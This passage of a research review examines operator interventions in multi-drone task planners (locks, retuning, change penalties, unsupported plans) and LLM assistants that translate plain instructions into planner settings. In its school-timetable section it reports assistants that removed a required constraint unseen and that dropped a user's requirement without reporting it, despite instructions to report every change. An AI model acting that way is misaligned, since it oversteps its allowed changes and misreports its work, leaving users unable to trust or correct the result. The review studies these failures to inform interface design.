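| Raise w past 0.5 | A–Z, B–Y, C–X | 2 | 5.4 | No |

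The swap moves fewer drones than the lock but costs almost twice as much. The operator ordered B's move, so it isn't strictly a side effect, but they may not have expected B's trip to take 12 minutes.

It is harder to judge whether retuning made the plan worse. At the old weight, the new plan is 5.4 points worse than plan 1, but at the new weight of 0.6 it is 1.8 points better. The new weight is the right one to use if the operator now cares more about exposure. If they raised it only to get A off the road, the old weight is fairer, and C's longer trip is a side effect.

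When each drone visits one site, each pairing has a fixed score and the planner finds the best plan, the changes caused by a lock form a single chain. For example, if an operator locks drone A to B's site, B might take C's site and C might take the one A left. Reassigning drones outside the chain wouldn't improve the plan, because any improvement there would have been available before the lock. In a group of a hundred drones, the chain could involve anywhere from two drones to all hundred.

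Retuning has no such limit, because a new weight can change the score of every pairing and start many separate chains at once, as it did in the hundred trios. A lock can also have wider effects when the planner gives each vehicle several tasks. In CBBA, a vehicle that loses a task also releases every task it claimed after that one, so one lock could reopen a large part of the plan.

### A penalty for each change

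The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the objective for each drone that changes task. If $T$ is total time, $E$ is total exposure, $n$ is the number of drones that change site and $p$ is the penalty for each, the planner minimises

$$T + wE + pn$$

With A locked to Y, the planner can choose only plan 3, which moves two drones, or plan 4, which moves three. It prefers plan 3 when

$$26.4 + 2p < 22.0 + 3p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 4.4.$$

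A penalty above 4.4 therefore keeps C assigned to Z and sends B to X, which is the same plan as the swap by hand. Compared with plan 4, the group spends two more minutes in the air and has 12 more points of exposure. The extra time and exposure might be worth it if C has almost reached Z or someone is waiting for its pictures, but the penalty applies even when nobody would mind C moving.

A different constraint can avoid most of this loss. If the operator bans A from X instead of locking it to Y, plan 6 scores only 0.2 points below plan 4. Plan 6 leaves B at Y and so moves one fewer drone, which means any penalty above 0.2 makes the planner choose it. An operator who just wants A off the road can therefore get a more stable plan with little loss in score, as long as they don't require A to go to Y.

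The penalty can also block changes that the operator wants. Instead of switching from plan 1 to plan 6 at $w = 0.5$, the planner now switches only when

$$13 + 19w > 22 + w + 2p, \quad \text{so} \quad w > 0.5 + \frac{p}{9}.$$

If $p$ is 4.5, the weight must exceed 1.0. An operator who raised it to 0.6 would see nothing happen and might think the control was broken. Designers could drop the penalty whenever the operator changes a weight, but that would remove the protection when changes can spread furthest. It is probably better to show the operator the best plan with the penalty and the best plan without it.

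The construction planner in *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* penalises changes to the schedule as well as to the assignments. The schedule penalty matters if a vehicle keeps its task but arrives much later, because a count of changed assignments would not include that delay.

*LAEI* (2026) describes a system for drone swarms that exchanges two drones' destinations only if this shortens their combined distance by more than a set margin, so that drones don't keep swapping back and forth. If the same rule were applied to scores, the system could improve on the operator's swap by exchanging B and C, which turns plan 3 into plan 4 and saves 4.4 points. But unless the operator had locked A, it could also undo the swap by exchanging A and B again, which saves 9.6 points.

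Lippi and colleagues' planner instead looks for a new plan only if the current one breaks a constraint, the tasks or resources change, or the cost of the remaining work shifts by more than a set fraction. Tasks already under way keep their allocation. This prevents pointless changes between interventions, but a lock that conflicts with the current plan would still let the planner reassign every task that hasn't started.

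Software could also show operators which new information would leave the plan unchanged. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem* (2020) gives a method for calculating how much costs can change before a different assignment becomes the best one, and applies it to vehicles whose assignments keep switching because of measurement errors. In the example, plan 1 remains the best as long as B's trip to Y gets less than 3.6 points worse and nothing else changes. The operator could therefore enter a headwind that adds three minutes to that trip without changing any assignments.

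### Repairs to plans for software agents

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed measurements, but of plans for teams of software agents, not vehicles. Each plan is a graph of subtasks, with links that carry results from one subtask to the next. An agent that specialises in code, mathematics, web search or common sense carries out each subtask. The planner was GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024.

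He and colleagues took 200 correct plans and damaged them in different ways, for example by deleting a subtask or giving it to the wrong agent. This produced 1,150 faulty plans. They then told the model what to repair and compared several methods:

- In full regeneration, the model saw the whole plan and wrote a new one.
- In partial regeneration, the model rewrote only a selected part, and that part's connections to the rest of the plan had to stay the same. The model saw the rest of the plan in one version of this method but not in the other.
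- In the edit-sequence method, the model saw the whole plan and wrote a list of edits, which software applied one by one.

Partial regeneration left all the other subtasks unchanged because the model could rewrite only the selected part. The edit sequences also left them unchanged. With full regeneration, at least 97% of the subtasks outside the target stayed the same for every type of repair, probably partly because the instructions named the subtasks to change.

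To test the repaired plans, He and colleagues ran those for mathematics problems and checked the final answers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Repair | Full regeneration | Partial, rest of plan hidden | Partial, rest of plan visible | Edit sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing subtask | 0.860 | 0.128 | 0.378 | 0.268 |
| Change a subtask's description | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
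| Change which agent does a subtask | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.860 |
| Merge consecutive subtasks | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.370 |
| Merge parallel subtasks | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.167 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.545 | 0.657 | 0.553 |

The average for edit sequences overstates their success because it leaves out 53 of the 250 plans, for which the model wrote an edit that the software couldn't apply. If we count those as failures, edit sequences led to the right answer for 109 plans (0.436), compared with 210 for full regeneration.

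The methods that left the rest of the plan alone did worst when a repair needed several coordinated changes. Adding a subtask, for example, also requires connecting it to the subtasks before and after it. He and colleagues think that small mistakes early in an edit sequence compound. Lack of context was probably part of the problem for partial regeneration, since the model added missing subtasks more successfully when it could see the rest of the plan.

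Full regeneration also did better on 51 faulty plans that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written by itself. It led to correct answers for about 20 of them, compared with one for partial regeneration. In this test, another language model had to find the faults and write the instructions. For partial regeneration, it also had to select the right part of the plan, which may have put that method at a disadvantage. Many of the faults were spread across the plan, so no small part contained them.

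Changing which agent does a subtask is the closest match to reassigning a vehicle. Full regeneration and edit sequences both scored 0.860 on this, or 43 of 50 plans. Full regeneration got the same score on three other types of repair, which suggests that about one plan in seven fails when the agents carry it out, even after a good repair. If so, both methods handled simple reassignments about as well as this test could measure.

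That is encouraging for both methods, but vehicles are harder to reassign than software agents. An agent can do many subtasks in the same plan, so giving it another doesn't leave a different one uncovered, whereas vehicle A can't go to Y without leaving X. A language model wrote the edit sequences, so the results don't measure how well people edit plans by hand.

Newer models would probably make better repairs too. When He and colleagues had three models write plans for 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read, while GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans and no unreadable ones. Whatever the model, measuring how much else changed isn't enough, because a method can leave the rest of a plan completely unchanged and still produce a plan that doesn't work.

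### Effort, control and risk

He and colleagues also asked 13 people at one research laboratory to each correct plans for answering eight questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. With a basic interface, participants could edit the graph by hand or describe a change in words and have the model regenerate the whole plan. A second interface also let them have the model rewrite a selected part, or merge and split subtasks.

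The extra tools did not improve accuracy or speed. Participants got 71% of questions right with the basic interface and 63% with the extra tools, and took about eight minutes per question with both. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

The participants' comments resemble the case for direct reassignment. With the basic interface, they rated manual edits 6.4 out of 7 for matching what they intended, compared with 5.6 for written requests, but found manual edits slightly more demanding. One participant said that with manual edits, you "know what will happen but more effort". Another avoided regenerating the whole plan, comparing it to "rolling a dice" and worrying that it could "blow up their plan".

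In the benchmark, full regeneration rarely disturbed the rest of a plan, so the fear that it would seems somewhat exaggerated. However, participants' own requests may have been less precise than the benchmark's instructions. Participants often asked the model for a large change and then corrected the details themselves, but none of them chose editing by hand without help as their favourite method.

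Participants also checked the plans less carefully as the session went on. At first they recalculated numbers and looked at intermediate results, but later they often accepted answers that looked plausible. He and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, which is believable because some sessions lasted nearly three hours. They observed the decline but did not measure its size.

They also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7 while checking declined. But the first rating was for information from language models in general, and the second was for the merge and split tools, so the two aren't really comparable.

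If drone operators tire in the same way, they will be most likely to miss side effects late in a mission. A participant in the study by He and colleagues asked for a display of the differences between the old and new plans, which would make checking easier.

The planner can also offer the operator a choice of plans. *A Recommendation System-based Framework for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Timetabling Rescheduling* (Ducharlet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software for maintenance timetables that suggests several ways to deal with a disruption, such as a technician's absence. A manager picks one, and the software quickly updates the timetable without a full optimisation. An operator who locked A to Y could similarly choose between plan 3, which leaves C alone, and plan 4, which has the better score, so nobody would have to decide in advance how large the penalty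 for a change should be.

### Experiments with the same vehicles

No published experiment appears to compare direct reassignment with retuning or locks when operators start from a planner's allocation of the same vehicles.

Ramchurn and colleagues come closest, but their manual condition had no planner. They also didn't report how many other assignments changed after each lock, although some operators redid the planner's rearrangements.

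The operators may also have missed some changes to the plan. Those using the planner sometimes looked away from the screen that showed the plan to help their partners label targets. Ramchurn and colleagues recommend designing controls so that users "correctly anticipate the impact of their inputs on multiple agents", but they did not test how well their own participants could do this.

The experiment by Clare and colleagues did not include direct reassignment, so it can't be used to compare direct reassignment with retuning. Operators with the one-goal interface made unauthorised attacks that might have been side effects of retuning, but the study's measures don't show how much of the plan changed each time an operator selected a new goal.

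Cummings and Bruni (2010) studied a related problem, mission planning, in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*. They tested three ways of dividing an allocation task between people and software, and found that none was clearly best across their measures.

In Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues' *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, participants could match cruise missiles to missions by hand or choose criteria and have the software propose matches. Each of the 16 participants in the analysis did two five-minute runs. In one, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds of using the software more often were about twice as high in that run, but overall performance did not differ significantly between the two runs.

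The best performer under time pressure used the software after the new orders arrived, then changed the assignments of two missiles by hand. This combination makes sense because the new orders affected the whole plan and the operator could still correct individual matches. But participants chose their own methods, so we can't tell from the experiment whether this one works better. Some participants refused to use the software because they didn't know the algorithm and had heard that its solutions weren't the best possible.

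*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software that turns a single instruction in ordinary language into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. Its developers plan to compare giving such instructions with planning waypoints by hand, measuring planning time, workload and how well people detect errors. This would show whether people notice mistakes in the software's plans, but not whether they notice what changes in a plan when they intervene.

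The most useful measurement would be the number of harmful changes that operators neither foresee nor notice before the vehicles act on them. Researchers could give operators the same purpose and vary only how they intervene, as in a test of whether intentions survive replans. Before seeing the new plan, operators would mark the vehicles they expected to change task. The researchers would compare these predictions with the actual changes and score the plan using everything the operator knew, including hazards missing from the planner's data.

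Some runs should contain a harmful change, such as sending C past the road that the operator wanted A to avoid. The researchers should also count uncovered sites and unexpectedly long trips, because otherwise direct orders would look harmless just because they leave other assignments unchanged. They should vary the size of the group and how much the vehicles compete for the same tasks, since a lock can affect at most three drones if 300 are split into separate trios, but could affect all 300 if they form one connected group.

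## Whether operators can express what they want in the planner's terms

An operator who changes the planner's inputs has to express what they want as weights, locks, bans and bounds. They can fail because no setting produces the plan they want, or because they can't find one that does. Language models can help by translating plain instructions into settings, but the translation can change an instruction's meaning.

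### Plans that no weight can produce

In the three-drone example, plan 4 sends A to Y, B to Z and C to X. It takes 21 minutes with 5 points of exposure, and every other plan is either slower or more exposed. Yet plan 4 never has the best score. It beats plan 1 only if

$$21 + 5w < 13 + 19w, \quad \text{so} \quad w > 0.571,$$

and it beats plan 6 only if

$$21 + 5w < 22 + w, \quad \text{so} \quad w < 0.25.$$

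No weight meets both conditions, however good the operator is at setting weights.

If the group flew the mission nine times, once with plan 1 and eight times with plan 6, it would take 21 minutes on average, the same as plan 4, but with 3 points of exposure instead of 5. The average score would be $21 + 3w$, compared with $21 + 5w$ for plan 4. At least one of the two plans must score as well as their average, so plan 1 or plan 6 beats plan 4 at any positive weight $w$. But the operator has only one mission to fly and can't fly a mixture.

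Researchers call such plans unsupported. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) states that when a problem has two quantities to optimize, no choice of weights makes an unsupported solution optimal. Das and Dennis (1997) examined the weaknesses of weighted-sum scoring in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. Unsupported plans aren't rare. When a problem consists of whole-number choices, such as which drone goes where, they may even be the majority of the plans worth considering, according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019). In the drone example, two of the four plans that no other plan beats on both time and exposure are unsupported.

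Operators can reach them by setting a bound. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a standard method that optimises one quantity and limits the others. The table shows what happens if the operator leaves $w$ at 0.2 and caps the group's total exposure.

| Cap on total exposure | Best plan | Total time | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or more | 1 | 13 | 19 |
| 12 to 18 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 to 11 | 4 | 21 | 5 |
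| 1 to 4 | 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 0 | None | – | – |

A cap of 10 therefore produces plan 4, and other caps produce the other three plans worth considering. This works only if the weight $w$ is low. If $w$ were 0.3, plan 6 would score 22.3 and plan 4 would score 22.5, so the planner would choose plan 6 under the same cap.

Extra weights could also produce plan 4. If each drone had its own weight on exposure, the operator could leave the weights for A and B at 0.2 and raise C's above 1. The planner would then keep C away from Z, and the best plan would include sending A to Y. But an operator who is worried about A is unlikely to think of making C more cautious.

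### Scales, rankings and missing goals

Even when the right weight exists, its size depends on the units. The planner measures time in minutes and switches from plan 1 to plan 6 at $w = 0.5$. If it measured time in seconds, it would switch at $w = 30$. An operator who learned to use one planner could badly misjudge the same setting on another.

Software can convert every quantity to a common scale, but then the result depends on the conversion. In one of Ceyhan's examples, a user asks for an equal balance between cost and delivery time. The options range from 5,000 to 101,000 euros and from 30 to 50 minutes. Ceyhan's software scales both ranges to the same length before applying equal weights, and picks an option that costs 9,000 euros and takes 36 minutes. Without the conversion, one euro would count as much as one minute. That is also a reasonable reading of "equal", but the software would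 then pick an option that costs about 5,000 euros and takes 39 minutes.

Priority levels spare operators from choosing numbers but convey less detail. With the two levels that Clare and colleagues offered, operators couldn't enter instructions that ranked three goals. A strict ranking would have allowed this, but it lets the planner worsen a lower goal by any amount for the smallest gain in a higher one. Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, tried strict rankings on a past case with 449 orders and 284 couriers. Equal weights gave a total pickup delay of 4 minutes and a total delivery delay of 368 minutes. Ranking pickup delay first removed those 4 minutes but raised the delivery delay to 2,034 minutes.

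Operators may find it easier to give a target for each quantity. The planner can then choose the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. With targets of 20 minutes and 4 points of exposure, plan 4 misses each by 1, while plan 6 misses the time target by 2 minutes and plan 1 misses the exposure target by 15 points. The planner therefore chooses plan 4. Targets have the same problem with units, since this calculation treats a minute and a point of exposure as equally important. However, the operator can compare the targets directly with the plan's results.

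Operators can't use any of these methods to express a goal that the designers left out, such as avoiding the road. To work around a missing goal, an operator has to know how the planner will respond to the goals it does have, which may be what one of Clare and colleagues' participants meant by having to "trick" the planner.

### Simulated conversations about a school timetable

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme relies on software to turn plain instructions into commands, which would spare operators from learning the planner's terms. The most detailed test of such translation is in school timetabling. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested language models that helped people choose start times for ten schools in San Francisco. Each school could start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 59,049 timetables. The planner's objective combined the largest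 number of students starting at the same time, which affects bus costs, with the average change from current start times.

Drossman and colleagues used language models to play the users too. They wrote 109 sets of preferences, each giving points for one school's start time, for keeping the peak number of students below a threshold and for keeping the average change below another threshold. For each set, they created a vague and a precise speaker. They also varied whether the simulated user could learn which of its preferences a timetable met, or only whether the timetable had the highest possible score. This produced 436 simulated users in roles such as parent or principal. Each talked with eight versions of the assistant, for a total of 3,488 conversations.

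The best assistant had four tools, which let it fix or forbid a school's start time, change a weight, put an upper bound on one of the two totals, or remove a constraint. A separate solver then computed the timetable.

| What the simulated user could do | Average score (best possible = 1) | Reached the best timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the initial timetable | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| Send one message | 0.70 | 16.7% |
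| Send one message, with instructions to share everything | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Hold a conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

Conversation helped much more than a fuller first message. Drossman and colleagues think this is because people discover what they care about by seeing proposals, much as Gaudreault and colleagues found in production planning. A simulated user might ask for a later start and object to crowding only after seeing a timetable that caused it.

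The results are probably optimistic for real operators. The simulated users could check whether they had reached the best timetable, which people can't do. Even so, the assistant succeeded in only 44.0% of conversations with vague speakers who received no other feedback. Conversations also averaged 6.5 turns, and someone supervising drones may have time for only one or two.

The test also leaves out the hardest cases for weights. Drossman and colleagues generated their target timetables by varying weights, so the assistant may never have needed a timetable like plan 4. The simulated users' preferences were thresholds, which suited an assistant that could set bounds. None of the four tools could directly record a drone operator's wish to avoid an unmapped road, although a ban on A going to X would come close.

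### What the assistant was allowed to change

Drossman and colleagues compared four designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Design | Average score | Reached the best timetable | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its own code, with no background on the problem | 0.81 | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| Writes code, with a description of the problem and a base model | 0.84 | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| Same, and receives results as a readable timetable | 0.88 | 54.8% | 6.1 |
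| Uses the four tools instead of writing code | 0.93 | 65.1% | 6.5 |

The first design often tried timetables one by one instead of optimising. This worked tolerably with ten schools but would be hopeless with hundreds. The second design sometimes misread the solver's output and presented the wrong timetable, so the user reacted to a plan that the solver hadn't produced.

The errors in the third design are more worrying because the user couldn't see them. In one conversation, the assistant offered to leave some schools without a start time, and the simulated principal agreed. The assistant then exempted a preschool from the rule that every school must have a start time. Its code also numbered the schools inconsistently, using zero-based numbering for one school and one-based numbering for another. The equivalent with drones would be to leave site X unvisited and present the result as a better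 plan.

The tools made this error impossible because none of them could remove the rule. When a request had no solution, the assistant said so and suggested which condition to relax. This is good evidence for giving a language model a few safe controls instead of free access to the planner. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Drossman and colleagues developed the instructions and tools with GPT-4.1. With GPT-5, the tools succeeded in 63.3% of conversations and the design without background in 44.7%, a smaller gap than with GPT-4.1. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the gap may be smaller still with newer models.

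Tools limit what a language model can change, but the user may still not learn exactly what it changed. In one sample conversation, a simulated parent asks for an earlier start at Ortega preschool, which the initial timetable puts at 9:30. The assistant tries 7:50 and then 8:40, and after eight turns the parent happily accepts a timetable with Ortega back at 9:30. The only difference from the initial timetable is that two high schools, with 3,077 students between them, have swapped start times.

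This was the best possible outcome by the parent's hidden scores, because less disruption and a smaller peak were worth more than an early start. The assistant's last reply presented Ortega's later start as a trade-off, but didn't mention that it had dropped the requirement for Ortega to start at 8:40, although its instructions told it to report every change to the model. A drone operator in this position could see that A was no longer going to Y without learning that their lock on A was gone.

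### The same words, translated differently

Ceyhan's tests on real courier data show that an assistant can translate similar requests inconsistently. When a user asked for a plan that "minimizes pickup duration", the assistant ranked that goal strictly first. When the user then asked for one that "minimizes delivery delay", the assistant instead weighted the goals, giving delivery delay 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The user asked twice for the lowest achievable delay and got weights both times. The assistant switched back to ranking only when the user named that method.

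The total delivery delay was 285 minutes both before and after that last change, so a user who saw only the results couldn't tell whether 285 was nearly as low as possible or the assistant had failed to look for the minimum. Ceyhan concludes that users need to see the settings and a history of earlier requests.

The planner's controls also limit how the assistant can translate a request. In the cost and delivery time example, the user asked for something between two earlier options, and the assistant set bounds around them. The courier software doesn't accept bounds, so the assistant answered the same kind of request by guessing weights. If the user wanted an unsupported plan, which no choice of weights can produce, better translation wouldn't help.

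Plain language also isn't clearly better than entering preferences directly. Ceyhan compared the assistant with one method that asks for targets and another that asks which quantities to improve and which to let worsen. A language model again played the user. Across 240 runs on abstract problems, the model found the best solution 70 times with the assistant, 103 times with targets and 80 times with the other method. With the assistant, it typically needed to look at 5 to 7 solutions per run instead of 9 to 25, and it did better when it had to continue for longer. However, each request took about 40 seconds, which would be slow for drones in flight.

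### People who mix words with direct edits

Two user studies suggest that describing goals in words works best alongside other controls. In *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025), 12 people planned day trips in cities they had never visited. Participants described their interests in words, and a language model turned these descriptions into a score and a visiting time for each attraction. Participants typed in the time limit, since people usually know that number. A solver then computed the route.

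All 24 trips planned this way met the time limit, whereas 4 of the 12 participants exceeded it when they used ordinary tools such as Google Maps and ChatGPT. Participants also had more confidence in the solver's plans, but they didn't rate those plans significantly higher for reflecting their preferences. Their greater confidence therefore isn't evidence that their preferences were translated better. With only 12 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

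The software could not represent some requests. For example, it had no constraint on the time of day, so it could not record that a traveller wanted an early lunch. Kuroki and colleagues point out that users don't know where such limits lie, so a request that looks like a small adjustment may require a different kind of planner. One participant also wanted to know why the software had left out certain places.

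*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) let people correct a plan directly after describing it in words. Thirty-five participants had two robot arms set a table, prepare a snack or clear up. They tried three interfaces, all of which let them reword their instructions and watch a simulation. The first hid the plan, the second showed its main steps, and the third also let participants open each step, change its values and reorder the plan.

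Participants felt more in control with the third interface than with the first (3.50 versus 3.15 out of 5) and rated the robot as more transparent (4.77 versus 4.34 out of 7). Showing participants the main steps without letting them edit made no significant difference to either rating. One participant said it was "much easier to input a value" than to describe where an object should go.

Participants reported more effort with the third interface, which allowed editing, than with the second, mainly on the easiest task, and they weren't significantly more successful with it. Some kept rewording a request to move an object a few inches when changing a number would have been quicker. Six participants found that similar instructions produced different plans. Operators may therefore need help choosing between words and edits, as well as access to both. For the drones, "send A to Y" is simpler to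 enter with two clicks than as a sentence, while "stay out of sight where you can" is hard to enter except as a sentence.

### What the operator has to see

Suppose the operator says "keep A off that road". A language model could turn this into a lock, a ban or a cap on exposure, and at $w = 0.2$ the planner would respond to each with plan 4. The operator can't tell them apart by looking at the plan. They differ only when something changes:

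| What the words became | Plan now | If C drops out | If $w$ later rises to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked to Y | A–Y, B–Z, C–X | A–Y, B–Z | A–Y, B–Z, C–X |
| A banned from X | A–Y, B–Z, C–X | A–Y, B–Z | A–Z, B–Y, C–X |
| Total exposure capped at 10 | A–Y, B–Z, C–X | A–X, B–Y | A–Z, B–Y, C–X |

The cap fails when C drops out because the two remaining drones can visit X and Y with only 9 points of exposure, so the planner sends A back past the road.

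The interface should at least name the control that changed, with its old and new values, and list any constraints that the change removed. It should also mark numbers that the operator never gave, such as the 10 in the cap. *SAILOR* (2026) describes an assistant that detects such numbers and asks the user about them. Asking gave better results than keeping the language model's guesses in tests with simulated users, but the developers haven't tested it with people.

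Displaying the change helps only if operators read it correctly. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether formal constraints would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish its task. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve constraints whether or not the constraints were valid, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Participants who already knew formal methods were especially overconfident. The constraints used a logical notation that is harder to read than "A banned from X", so operators would probably do better with a ban. But an interface that shows operators a formula to approve could falsely reassure them.

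Operators may find concrete cases easier to judge. Before applying the change, the software could look for a situation where the possible translations lead to different plans and ask the operator about it. "If C drops out, may A go to X?" separates the cap from the other two readings. "May A go to Z if that becomes the better plan?" separates the lock from the ban. The answers would show which of the three the operator meant, and the operator wouldn't need to know what a bound is. The software should ask only when the readings differ in a way that matters, since every question takes time.

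Automatic checks could remove some errors before the operator sees them. For instance, *VeriSimpl* (2026) uses a solver to produce simpler questions that a language model can use to check its own formulation. Such a check compares the formulation with the operator's words, so it can't recover a reason the operator never mentioned.

### Mistranslations that operators approve

Settling this point would require measuring how often operators approve a change that doesn't do what they meant. That rate can't be inferred from simulated users' success rates, because those users knew their own preferences exactly and could check the result. The trip planners' results suggest that it can't be inferred from ratings of confidence or control either.

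In an experiment, operators would learn a fact such as the position of the road and then instruct the planner under time pressure. Some would set weights, locks and bounds themselves, and others would use plain language, with or without a display of the resulting change. After approving each change, they would predict what the planner would do if a drone dropped out or a weight changed. The researchers would run those cases and count the approved changes that did not achieve what the operator wanted.

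Some missions should require an unsupported plan, meaning one that no setting of the weights can produce, so that operators who have only weights can't succeed. The researchers should report those missions separately, to distinguish failures caused by missing controls from failures caused by poor translation. In other missions, they should insert a wrong translation that produces the right plan at first, such as the exposure cap. If operators who can see the change still approve it, a better display won't be enough, and the software will have to ask them about specific cases before it acts.
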